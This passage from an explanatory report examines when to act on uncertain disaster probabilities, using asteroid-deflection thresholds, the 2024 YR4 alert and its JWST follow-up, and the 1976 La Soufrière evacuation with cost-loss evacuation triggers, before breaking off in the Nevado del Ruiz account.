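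Apophis will pass close to the Earth in 2029. Astronomers had identified a strip of space 600 metres wide, called a *keyhole*, through which it might pass. If it did, the Earth's gravity would bend its orbit so that it hit the Earth seven years later. Before 2029, engineers would only have to push Apophis far enough to miss the keyhole. Afterwards, they would have to push it far enough to miss the Earth, which is in effect 27,600 kilometres wide because of its gravity. That is more than 45,000 times the width of the keyhole, so it was much better to push early, and the spacecraft would have had to leave in about 2021.

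Schweickart and colleagues expected that in 2021, after 17 years of tracking, the uncertainty in where Apophis would pass would still be about 30 kilometres. Even if it was heading straight for the keyhole, they wrote, the calculated chance of impact would be only 1 in 125 or less. That number follows if the 30 kilometres is the standard deviation of a bell curve. The probability of passing through a narrow strip at the peak of the curve is the width of the strip divided by √(2π), or about 2.5, standard deviations:

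0.6 km ÷ (2.5 × 30 km) = 0.008, or 1 in 125.

If the keyhole were away from the peak, the probability would be even lower. An agency that had to launch in 2021 would therefore have had to act on a probability of at most 0.8%. That is below the 1% at which SMPAG now starts planning and less than a tenth of the American threshold for a prevention mission. If it had waited for either threshold, it could have lost the chance to make the small push.

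Most missions launched at a probability of 0.8% would still be unnecessary, so the paper recommends gathering more evidence first. Steve Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had suggested that if observations in 2013 did not rule out an impact, an agency should send a radio transponder to Apophis to determine its orbit more precisely before the 2021 launch date. Schweickart and colleagues preferred a single spacecraft, an "asteroid tugboat", that would fly alongside the asteroid, measure its orbit by radio and push it only if the danger proved real.

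They were promoting their own design, and the tugboat needed a kind of advanced engine that NASA had recently stopped developing. But their point about keyholes applies to any spacecraft, and it shows why a probability threshold works badly when the probability cannot rise until somebody sends a probe.

Nobody had to make the decision, because by 2013 astronomers had ruled out an impact in 2036, eight years before the launch date. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (Boley and Byers, 2021) cites a NASA announcement from March 2021 that the Earth is safe from Apophis for at least a hundred years. Schweickart and colleagues could not have known in 2006 that the impact would be ruled out before the commitment deadline.

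### What officials did with a 72% chance

The hypothetical asteroid in the American exercise of April 2024 had a 72% chance of hitting Earth in 14 years, which was above all the probability thresholds. It was most likely 100 to 320 metres across but could have been anywhere from 60 to 800 metres. The possible impact points ran from the South Pacific across North America and the Atlantic to Spain, North Africa and Saudi Arabia. An impact could affect anywhere from no one to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000.

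The participants discussed whether to wait seven months for the telescopes, start a flyby probe or start a larger probe that would stay with the asteroid. If engineers rushed the flyby probe, it could launch in November 2025 and reach the asteroid in July 2027, a year earlier than on the normal schedule. The participants also suggested encouraging other countries to send their own probes, in case one failed. For another $200–300 million, engineers could equip the larger probe to also push the asteroid.

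Nobody opposed sending a probe. NASA found that many participants wanted as much information as possible, as early as possible, but doubted that anyone would pay for it until the risk was clearer. The cost-loss rule suggests that waiting would have been a mistake. At a 72% chance of impact, a $400 million flyby is worthwhile if its information would reduce the damage from a real impact by at least about $560 million, a tiny fraction of the damage an asteroid of this size could do to a populated region.

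New telescope observations would show whether the asteroid was going to hit and narrow down where, but only a spacecraft could do much to reduce the uncertainty about its mass and structure. Engineers need to know both to design a mission that will deflect it. If Congress insisted on a 100% chance of impact before paying for a probe, it would therefore delay getting this information.

NASA's senior leaders proposed a cheaper course in the meantime. They would look for spacecraft already in flight or under construction that they could redirect to the asteroid, and start design studies immediately so that work could begin when funding arrived. This would let NASA act in stages, but a redirected spacecraft may lack the right instruments.

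The exercise is weak evidence about what a government would do. About 95 people took part over two days, they had no real money to spend, and their prediction about Congress was a guess. But many of them came from the agencies that would have to ask for the money, so their doubts deserve some weight.

### Whether one threshold can suit every asteroid

The SMPAG criteria use the same 1% probability threshold for a 50-metre asteroid and a 1-kilometre one. The National Science and Technology Council estimates that the smaller would release about as much energy as 10 million tonnes of TNT, and that the larger would release about 10,000 times as much and cause hundreds of millions of casualties.

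Suppose the larger asteroid would kill 100 million people and a $10 billion campaign would certainly stop it. At a 0.1% chance of impact, the campaign would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each. Governments routinely pay more than that to save a life, so waiting for the chance to reach 10%, or even 1%, would make little sense if the deadline was near.

Several years before SMPAG agreed its criteria, Boslough (2011) proposed an alternative in *Impact Decision Support Diagrams*. He suggested a three-dimensional chart of an asteroid's size, its probability of impact and the time left. Experts would divide the chart into regions and recommend an action for each, such as studying the asteroid, building hardware or launching. As astronomers learned more, the asteroid would move through the chart, and the recommendation would change when it entered a new region. To allow for uncertainty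 about size, Boslough would treat every asteroid as three standard deviations larger than the best estimate.

This is closer to what the cost-loss rule requires, because the trigger can fall as the possible damage grows or the deadline approaches. But Boslough drew his boundaries only as illustrations, and experts would still have to agree on where to put them. SMPAG deliberately chose simple thresholds. Officials from many countries can remember 1% and 10% and check for themselves whether an asteroid has crossed them. The thresholds also don't stop anyone from acting sooner.

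The American benchmarks take some account of an asteroid's size through their tests of likely deaths and costs. These tests can rule out a mission against an asteroid too small to do much harm, but they can't bring forward a mission against a very large one, which must still have a 10% chance of hitting.

This may matter less in practice than it seems, because astronomers have already found most of the largest asteroids. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, told a scientific meeting that she worries more about medium-sized ones, according to *Hälyttävä havainto*, a news report from the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset. NASA knows the location of only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across. Asteroids of that size are big enough to devastate a region, so the damage still varies widely among the asteroids most likely to surprise us.

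### Planning without a promise to launch

Another objection is that the thresholds start discussions but don't oblige anyone to launch a mission. Under the American wording, the country should "consider" one. NASA found after the 2024 exercise that both the SMPAG and the American documents mainly cover when to act and give little help in choosing between missions. It also found that neither the United States nor the international community had a clear process for choosing.

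A binding rule would be hard to write because asteroids differ so much in size, orbit and warning time. It would also require governments to promise large sums years in advance. Boslough argues that politicians will always make the final decision, partly on political and diplomatic grounds, and that the specialists' job is to make sure "go" is an option. Planning at 1% does this if it starts early enough and leads to real preparation.

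Plans are of little use without spacecraft to carry them out. NASA has changed an asteroid's orbit once, in 2022, by crashing a probe called DART into a small asteroid moon. Verkkouutiset reports that Nancy Chabot, who led that mission, says no second DART is ready to launch. An American survey of priorities in planetary science recommended that the next planetary defence demonstration, after DART and a new space telescope, be a practice flyby of an asteroid about 50 to 100 metres across. Such practice could shorten the time between a decision and a launch, and it can be done before any asteroid reaches a threshold.

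A US Space Command participant in the 2024 exercise suggested a different way to make the thresholds firmer. Governments would first decide how much risk they would accept, then plan missions to meet that limit. Planners had usually started by listing the possible missions, then calculated how much risk would remain after each. Agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance would not guarantee funding, but it would make it harder for officials to keep asking for more certainty once a threat appeared.

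### When a mission creates a risk

An unnecessary mission could make an impact more likely as well as waste money, a risk the calculations so far have left out. Boley and Byers use Apophis as their example because its close approach in 2029 has attracted so many proposed missions. Several keyholes lie near its path, and a spacecraft that hit the asteroid by accident might knock it towards one of them and create an emergency. Private companies could also launch missions, for publicity or to test technology, without coordinating with space agencies.

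Boley and Byers therefore argue that agencies should coordinate their visits to asteroids like Apophis, change some missions and, in extreme cases, severely limit others even if that sets back science. National regulators could require companies to consult SMPAG before they get a launch licence, and the UN Security Council could require states to do the same. Boley and Byers do not think Apophis is dangerous now, and they don't call for severe restrictions on missions to it before 2029.

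Caution can also be a reason to intervene earlier than the thresholds allow. Boley and Byers consider moving an asteroid that poses no known threat into a "safe harbour", an orbit that misses the keyholes and keeps the long-term risk as low as possible. A spacecraft called a gravity tractor could do this by hovering nearby and pulling the asteroid with its own weak gravity. In their simulations of Apophis, a year or less of pulling was enough to shift the asteroid's flyby of Earth towards a possibly safer position. But if the spacecraft failed halfway, it might leave the asteroid in a keyhole. They would allow such a mission only after independent scientific review, full international collaboration and broad agreement.

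Missions against a real threat have similar dangers. Schweickart and colleagues point out that a failed deflection could endanger people who had not been at risk before. A hard impact might also break the asteroid into pieces. *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2025) examines how hard a spacecraft could push the invented asteroid from the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference exercise. It explains that planners usually prefer to move an asteroid intact, because several fragments could prolong the problem.

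The American benchmarks answer part of this objection by requiring that a prevention mission be much more likely to help than to harm. A spacecraft that stays with the asteroid reduces the danger further, because controllers can measure the orbit before pushing the asteroid and can stop if something looks wrong. But the reconnaissance benchmark has no test for harm, even though Boley and Byers worry about an accidental collision during such a visit. The chance that a collision would send an asteroid through a keyhole is probably very small, and for most asteroids it would not justify going without information about a real threat. For an asteroid with many keyholes close to its path, planners could reduce the risk by choosing a flight path that would miss the asteroid even if the spacecraft lost contact with Earth.

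## Asteroid 2024 YR4: launch dates that came before certainty

Asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% warning threshold in January 2025, the first asteroid to do so since IAWN and SMPAG agreed on that threshold. SMPAG had to interrupt its exercise on the invented asteroid 2024 PDC25, according to the minutes of a meeting IAWN (2025) held that February.

A telescope in Chile had found the real asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was already fading as it moved away. Telescopes on the ground would lose it in the spring of 2025 and, because it takes about four years to go round the Sun, would not see it again until June 2028. If it hit the Earth, it would do so on 22 December 2032.

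### How the threat to the Earth came and went

The main account of the episode is by Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for which he interviewed 36 specialists at NASA's request. His dates, together with the statements that IAWN and SMPAG issued at the time, give this sequence:

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Astronomers discover the asteroid and make the first calculations |
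| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | Three calculation centres agree that it has crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first warning |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations bring it back under the threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues its final notice |

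The 3.1% was NASA's figure. The European Space Agency's peak was 2.8%, and that of NEODyS, an Italian centre, was 2.3%.

IAWN's first warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across and could do blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. SMPAG starts planning missions only for asteroids over 50 metres, so it was uncertain whether this one qualified. SMPAG met online on 31 January and in person on 5 February, and both times concluded that it was too early to act. It said it would reconsider by early May, or sooner if the threat grew.

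2024 YR4 qualified for formal mission planning under SMPAG's brightness limit. An asteroid as dark as the limit assumes would have had to be about 125 metres across to look as bright as 2024 YR4. But the thresholds are only guidance. NASA reasoned that formal planning could wait until the end of April or May with little time lost, because astronomers would by then have collected most of the evidence they could get before 2028. Several specialists began studying possible missions anyway.

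Waiting was reasonable because new observations were arriving almost daily and SMPAG had set a date for reviewing its decision. Without that date, it could have put off the decision until after a launch deadline had passed. IAWN also agreed in advance to issue another notice if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to observe.

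### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Astronomers never know an asteroid's orbit exactly. They calculate a long, thin zone of points through which it might pass when it reaches the Earth's neighbourhood. If all the points are equally likely and the Earth lies inside the zone, then

chance of impact ≈ width of the Earth ÷ length of the zone.

The figures in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) put Earth's effective width for the asteroid at 16,400 kilometres, allowing for Earth's gravity.

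Suppose the zone is 1.6 million kilometres long. The chance of impact is 16,400/1,600,000, or about 1%. New observations halve the zone to 800,000 kilometres, with the Earth still inside, and the chance doubles to 2%. At 530,000 kilometres, it is 3.1%. The next observations shorten the zone to 200,000 kilometres, and the chance becomes 8.2% if the Earth is still inside or zero if it is outside. In reality the asteroid is more likely to pass near the middle of the zone than near the ends, so the probability falls over several days instead of all at once.

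*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the observations behind the real rise and fall in the impact probability. Telescopes with mirrors about 2 metres across followed the asteroid until the probability peaked. A full Moon then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. When the sky was dark enough again, only larger telescopes could measure the asteroid well. Their observations in the second half of February put the Earth outside the zone.

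A rising probability will not necessarily keep rising. When the zone is about to halve, the Earth has roughly an even chance of staying inside it, so a probability of 1% will become either 2% or zero, and the average is still 1%. Specialists expected the rise. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. IAWN warned that it could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April, though it was more likely to fall below 1%.

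Dismissing the 3% because such probabilities usually fall to zero would have been just as wrong. About three in every hundred asteroids with a 3% chance of impact should hit, and their probabilities rise to 3% in the same way as those of the asteroids that miss.

### The Moon, and a timetable for missions

The zone still included the Moon but no longer the Earth. When the asteroid faded from view in May 2025, it had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. By then astronomers had used the infrared James Webb Space Telescope to measure its diameter at 60 metres, give or take 7.

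*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates that the impact would have released as much energy as 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and left a crater about a kilometre wide. The main danger was debris. Barbee and colleagues cite a study in which the number of tiny meteoroids passing through low Earth orbit could rise to up to 1,000 times the normal level for a few days, which might threaten astronauts and satellites.

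In September 2025, Barbee and colleagues, engineers and scientists mostly from NASA and American national laboratories, found that deflecting the asteroid was impractical. To deflect it efficiently by crashing into it, a spacecraft would have to leave by July 2028 and strike when the asteroid was near its closest point to the Sun. But the asteroid's mass could be anywhere from about 50,000 to 710,000 tonnes, and a push strong enough to move a heavy asteroid might break up a light one. There was no time to measure the mass with a probe before designing the spacecraft. Deflection with a nuclear explosive would have needed a launch in late 2028, but a spacecraft able to stay beside the asteroid usually takes at least five years to build.

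The alternative was to shatter the asteroid into pieces no more than 10 metres across and scatter them widely. A heavy spacecraft could do this by hitting the asteroid at high speed (*kinetic disruption*), or a nuclear device by exploding nearby. Both methods should work across nearly the whole range of likely masses, so engineers could start building before they knew the mass. Barbee and colleagues still strongly preferred to send a probe first.

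They say an interplanetary spacecraft typically takes three to five years from approval to launch. Counting back from their example launches gives the latest month in which work could start:

| Mission | Launch | Latest start if it takes 5 years | Latest start if it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyby to study the asteroid | December 2028 | December 2023 | December 2025 |
| Nuclear disruption, first example | December 2029 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
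| Kinetic disruption, first example | April 2030 | April 2025 | April 2027 |
| Nuclear disruption, last example | October 2031 | October 2026 | October 2028 |
| Kinetic disruption, last example | April 2032 | April 2027 | April 2029 |

Ground telescopes would not see the asteroid again until June 2028. By then, all these deadlines would have passed if the spacecraft took five years to build, and only the last two launches would still be possible if they took three. Both of those spacecraft would reach the asteroid in September 2032, three months before the possible impact, leaving no time for another attempt if they failed. Waiting for full certainty would also have meant missing the best chance to study the asteroid first. A probe could still launch in 2032, but it would arrive too late to help design the disruption mission. Even the 2028 observations might not have completely settled whether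 the asteroid would hit.

Existing spacecraft had deadlines too. NASA could have diverted Psyche, which was on its way to another asteroid, in June or July 2026, but only by giving up its main mission. It could have diverted OSIRIS-APEX, which was heading for Apophis, between September 2026 and June 2027, but the spacecraft could then at best have flown past Apophis instead of staying with it. Two small probes called Janus, which were in storage, could have launched in June 2028 if engineers had reassembled them first.

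### Starting work without promising to finish

Barbee and colleagues suggest starting development before June 2028, with "off-ramps" where the project could stop if the impact became less likely, and with other uses for the spacecraft. This is a staged move, and for the flyby probe it is close to a no-regret move. 2024 YR4 was the right size for the practice flyby that American scientists had already recommended, so a probe would have been useful even if the asteroid was going to miss the Moon. If the Moon was safe, the probe could leave in November 2029 instead of December 2028, giving the engineers 11 more months.

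The case for the disruption spacecraft was weaker. The National Science and Technology Council estimated that a prevention mission would cost $400–800 million. At a 4% chance of impact, that spending makes sense only if it would prevent $10–20 billion of damage, and nobody had shown that the debris would do so much harm. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* quotes Kathryn Kumamoto, head of the planetary defence programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, as saying there was "a reasonable chance" that people would have tried to stop the asteroid if studies had shown a substantial threat to spacecraft.

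Early design work alone could still have been worthwhile at a 4% chance of impact. Barbee and colleagues are optimistic, though, in suggesting that an early start need not waste resources. A camera or propulsion system might suit another mission, but much of the work on a spacecraft built to shatter one asteroid would probably have no other use.

### Two observations in February 2026

Astronomers had a cheaper way to reduce the uncertainty. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, an international team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb telescope might detect the asteroid, which most people had assumed could not be seen again until 2028. It would be just bright enough, and close enough to stars with precisely known positions, for astronomers to measure its position accurately.

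*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had detected. The team observed it on 18 and 26 February. Three groups within the team measured its position independently and got consistent results.

The effect on the forecast is easiest to see along the line of points where the asteroid might pass in 2032, measured in kilometres from the Earth:

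| | Distance along the line |
|---|---|
| Points that would mean hitting the Moon | 257,870 to 260,500 |
| Estimate before the observations | 269,000 ± 23,000 |
| Estimate after the observations | 280,610 ± 720 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Before the observations, the points that would lead to a lunar impact lay near the middle of a wide bell curve and had a combined probability of about 4%. Afterwards, the nearest of them was 20,110 kilometres, or 28 standard deviations, from the new estimate, so an impact was no longer possible. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

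Barbee and colleagues had expected a successful observation to raise or lower the probability substantially without settling the matter. It did settle the matter, partly because the measurements were about twice as precise as the team had aimed for. At that precision, the observations would have failed to rule out an impact only if the new estimate had fallen within about 2,200 kilometres (three standard deviations) of the points that meant hitting the Moon. Based on the earlier forecast, the chance of that was about 11%, so the observations had almost a nine in ten chance of ruling the impact out.

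They could not have confirmed an impact with the same confidence. If the new estimate had fallen exactly in the middle of those points, the asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon would have been about 93%. Officials who insisted on certainty would still have had to wait until 2028.

### When to buy information and when waiting is dangerous

The February observations were valuable mainly because they settled the question more than two years before ground telescopes could. If engineers had already started on a disruption spacecraft, they could have stopped then instead of spending money until June 2028. NASA also had the answer before it needed to decide whether to divert Psyche or OSIRIS-APEX. The observations required only some time on a telescope that was already in space.

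Getting information earlier is not always worthwhile. In February 2025 NASA considered using its Lucy spacecraft, which is on a mission to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, to observe 2024 YR4. Lucy's observations might have made estimates of the asteroid's orbit ten times more precise, but ground telescopes could achieve the same improvement within a month, without the cost and risk of interrupting Lucy's mission. NASA didn't pursue the idea.

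Radar measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The American radar at Goldstone could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December 2024, when nobody yet knew it deserved special attention. The larger radar at Arecibo, which collapsed in 2020, could have observed it later. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Borzych that observations from Arecibo would probably have taken the asteroid off the list of threats early on. NASA has since tried automatic alerts to tell observers sooner about asteroids that may be dangerous.

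Old images can also supply evidence without a long wait. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on searches of earlier images, explains that one sighting from a previous pass would have extended the record over several years and could have confirmed or ruled out an Earth impact. In 2004, astronomers ended the alert over the asteroid Apophis within days by finding images taken three months before its discovery. Searchers had found no reliable image of 2024 YR4 from an earlier pass by the time the threat to the Earth ended.

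Nobody built a spacecraft during either alert, and the asteroid was harmless both times. These outcomes don't show that waiting was safe, because an asteroid with a 4% chance of hitting the Moon will usually miss.

The telescope could also have failed to find the asteroid. The February dates were the only good opportunities in 2026, so the probability would then have stayed at about 4% until June 2028. If the February observations had shown that an impact was likely, engineers starting that month would have had two years and ten months before the December 2028 flyby launch, slightly less than the shortest usual build time. They would have had about four years and two months before the first kinetic disruption launch, for which Barbee and colleagues had allowed four and a half years. A nuclear mission launching in December 2030 would still have been possible, with nearly five years to prepare.

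Astronomers quickly ruled out an impact with the Earth, but even that depended on the asteroid's size. De Wit and colleagues calculate that if an asteroid about 10 metres across had followed the same path, astronomers could still have discovered it in December 2024. But it would have become too faint for ground telescopes in early February, while its chance of hitting the Earth was above 1%. Without the James Webb telescope, astronomers could not have ruled out an impact before the asteroid faded from view.

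## Two volcano crises: La Soufrière in 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz in 1985

Astronomers can usually find out whether an asteroid will hit by observing it again, but volcanologists can watch a restless volcano for months and still not know whether it will erupt, because they cannot see the molten rock underground. In August 1976, officials on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated about 73,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière, and the eruption they feared never came. In November 1985, officials in Colombia had not evacuated the town of Armero when the volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted, and mudflows killed more than 20,000 people.

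### Earthquakes, steam and a disputed ash sample

La Soufrière normally produced about 15 recorded earthquakes a month. The rate began to rise in July 1975, and from March to early July 1976 it was about 45 times normal. Feuillard, who headed the local observatory, warned the prefect in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, who represented the French government on the island, asked for an evacuation plan and made it public in April 1976. The French president visited in May and asked for a policy of zero risk. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a detailed timeline.

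The first and largest explosion came on 8 July. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect asked everyone to return to normal life, and by 22 July nearly all of them were home.

The explosion was *phreatic*, meaning underground water had flashed into steam and thrown out old rock. Scientists needed to know whether magma (molten rock) was also rising, because a *magmatic* eruption could send pyroclastic flows, fast-moving clouds of hot gas and ash, into the towns below. Most assumed that the most violent explosion would probably come at or near the start of such an eruption, as it had in 1902 on Martinique, where Mont Pelée destroyed the town of St Pierre. If they were right, the commitment deadline for an evacuation would come before anyone saw magma at the surface.

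Scientists disagreed about whether there was magma at La Soufrière. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris, arrived in mid-July 1976. He thought there was no magma and that clear signs would precede any major eruption. He reassured the prefect and left for Ecuador on 26 July.

The signs then grew worse. On 10 August Tomblin, a volcano specialist from Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was, which makes the overall chance 12.5%. Two days later the volcano vented ash that seemed to be 40% fresh volcanic glass, which would have meant that new magma was close to the surface. On 15 August Tomblin, Feuillard and Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, told officials that the process was irreversible and that everyone in the danger area had to leave.

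The prefect ordered the evacuation that morning. About 33,600 people had left since 12 August, and the remaining 40,000 were out by nine in the evening, without injuries. About 2,000 refused to go. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000, although Tomblin's figures six days earlier had implied that a large eruption was unlikely.

Tazieff came back on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. The next day an explosion caught him at the summit with several other scientists, including Claude Allègre, the institute's new director. It injured Tazieff, but he still said that people could safely return to work during the day. In mid-September Allègre and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. A few days later, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found no fresh glass in the July ash, and Allègre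 told the prefect that there was none. Scientists later traced the supposedly fresh fragments to pumice from an eruption in about 1530.

The institute removed Tazieff from his post in October, and he resigned. He had been right to reject the report of fresh glass, and no magma ever erupted, but he may have been wrong about what was happening underground. The more widely accepted explanation today is a "still-born" magmatic eruption, in which heat and gas from the magma reservoir reached the water above it but the magma stalled.

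### Going home in stages, and the cost

Officials reopened the evacuated area gradually. From 6 September people could work in most of it during the day, and officials later installed sirens to warn them. From early October residents could stay overnight in four of the towns. In November an international scientific committee endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that everyone go home, but many residents of the two towns most affected by ash and gas did not want to return. The evacuation formally ended on 15 December, although the last of the volcano's 26 explosions came in March 1977.

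Nobody died at La Soufrière. Hincks and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, or about $4,600 per evacuee, excluding uninsured belongings and livestock. *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision* (1976) describes heavy losses to farming and tourism, looting, and political conflict between the prefect and his opponents.

Some of the damage outlasted the crisis. According to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015), the government had already planned to move the banana port from Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre. The evacuation strengthened that policy, and the loss of the port helped ruin Basse-Terre's economy. Many people still believe that officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons. The scientists' public quarrel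 also left islanders distrustful of science, partly because a few experts had presented their opinions as competing truths instead of explaining how much was unknown.

### What the evidence supported

Nearly four decades later, Hincks and colleagues tried to calculate how likely an eruption had been, using only the observations available in 1976. They used a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Experts estimate, for example, how often sulphur dioxide would appear if magma were rising and if it were not. A computer then works backwards from the observed signs to the probability that magma was rising, and from there to the probability of an eruption within three months.

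The network combined ten kinds of observation, including earthquakes, gas, ground tilt and glass in the ash. Seven volcanologists met for two days in 2007 to estimate the probabilities it needed. They gave a middle estimate and a range for each of 62 quantities. The researchers weighted all seven experts equally, then ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from the combined ranges so that the result reflected the experts' uncertainty.

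| Date | Chance of a magmatic eruption or blast within three months |
|---|---|
| July 1975 to early July 1976 | Very probably below 1% |
| 9 July 1976 | 30% (median) |
| 13 August 1976 | Slightly lower than on 9 July |
| 31 August 1976 | About 40% (mean) |

The last figure is the best known, but it applies to a date two weeks after the evacuation order. The estimate for 13 August is closer to what officials could have known when they decided to evacuate. The peak at the end of August also partly reflects the mistaken reports of fresh glass. Even at that peak, the most likely outcome was no eruption of any kind, at 50%.

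Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was "rational and defensible", and that the evidence did not justify the very definite views some scientists expressed. No single sign strongly indicated whether the volcano would erupt. Shallow earthquakes were the most informative observation, while the tilt and sulphur dioxide measurements of the time added little.

The probabilities are rough. The experts already knew how the crisis had ended, and they admitted that they could not fully return to the scientific thinking of 1976. At least three of the paper's four authors were among the seven experts, and one of them had helped to monitor the volcano during the crisis. The paper also acknowledges that some of its estimates may be too high, particularly for a sudden blast. Even if the true probability was well below 30%, the evacuation could have been justified, depending on its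 cost and how many lives it might save.

### How low a probability can justify moving people

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, adapted the cost-loss rule to this problem. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, write the criterion as

*p* > (*R*/*V*)/*E*,

where *p* is the probability of a dangerous eruption, *R* is the cost of the evacuation per person, *V* is what society will pay to save a life, and *E* is the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the eruption came.

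Marzocchi and Woo apply it to Vesuvius, near Naples. To estimate *V*, they use an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move away from the volcano permanently. A long-term resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the government was in effect offering €860,000 for each life it expected to save. They round this down to €800,000, about 25 times Italy's annual economic output per person. A three-month evacuation would cost about a quarter of a year's output per person, or €8,000, so *R*/*V* is 0.01. If a dangerous eruption would kill a tenth of the evacuees had they stayed, officials should evacuate when the chance of one passes 10%.

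A volcanologist may be reluctant to call for an evacuation at a probability of 10%, but Marzocchi and Woo point out that a resident may find even a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable.

The trigger rises in proportion to the length of the evacuation and falls as the share of people it would save increases. With the Vesuvius assumptions about *R* and *V*, it works out as follows:

| Length of evacuation | Trigger if it would save 10% of evacuees | Trigger if it would save 75% |
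|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Three months | 10% | 1.3% |
| Six months | 20% | 2.7% |

*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, on the volcanic field under Auckland in New Zealand, gives evacuation triggers of about 0.8% for three months and 0.3% for one month at a value of NZ$4.46 million per life. At NZ$1.8 million per life, the triggers rise to about 2% and 0.7%.

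A very short closure can be justified at an even lower probability of eruption. Woo (2018), in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, considers Mount Ontake in Japan, which erupted without much warning on a Saturday in September 2014 and killed at least 58 hikers. Keeping a hiker off the mountain that day would have cost perhaps $100 in lost enjoyment, while a life is valued at $10 million in Japan. About a fifth of the hikers died, and they were exposed for about a fifth of the day, so an eruption at a random time that day would have had about a 1 in 25 chance of killing a given hiker. Closing the crater was therefore worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that day was above 1 in 4,000.

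A longer evacuation also protects people from more of the danger, so its length is not always an argument against it. If the chance of an eruption is 30% over three months and the danger is spread evenly, the chance in each month is about 11%. That is well above the 3.3% trigger for a one-month evacuation, so officials should keep renewing the evacuation until the monthly chance falls below that trigger. The decision is hardest when the danger may have passed but nobody can tell, because each extra month costs as much as the first and may protect no one.

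The main evacuation on Guadeloupe lasted four months. If it would have saved a tenth of the evacuees in an eruption, as in the Vesuvius example, the trigger is an eruption probability of 13.3%. The probability in the re-analysis is about twice that, while Tomblin's 12.5% is just below it. Using the actual cost gives a similar result. At a 30% chance of eruption, the evacuation would have saved about 2,200 people on average, at about $155,000 each, or roughly $600,000 in 2009 prices. This is well below the €800,000 per life that Marzocchi and Woo use. At 12.5%, it would have saved about 920 people on average, at roughly $1.4 million each in 2009 prices, which is somewhat above their figure.

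The figure of one tenth comes from Vesuvius, and the right share for La Soufrière could have been quite different. But the calculation supports the conclusion Hincks and colleagues drew from their own probabilities, and it makes the decision look closer when based on the estimate officials had at the time. It also shows that the prefect did not need to claim near-certainty. He could have told people that the volcano would probably not erupt but that they should leave anyway.

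### A year of warnings at Nevado del Ruiz

Nevado del Ruiz is a Colombian volcano more than 5,000 metres high. In 1985 snow and ice covered about 25 square kilometres of it, so even a small eruption could melt enough ice to send *lahars*, or volcanic mudflows, down the river valleys. Scientific American's *November 13, 1985* notes that a mudflow after the 1845 eruption killed 1,000 people in the Lagunillas valley. The town of Armero stood where that valley opens onto the plain.

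Nevado del Ruiz became restless in November 1984, with earthquakes, more gas and small steam explosions. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) records that scientists installed seismographs only in the late spring and summer of 1985. Voight's *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990), the most thorough account of the official response, describes how institutions long doubted the danger, until a steam explosion on 11 September persuaded them to prepare in earnest. In October, scientists produced a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of mudflows, but it had little effect on the people it was meant to protect.

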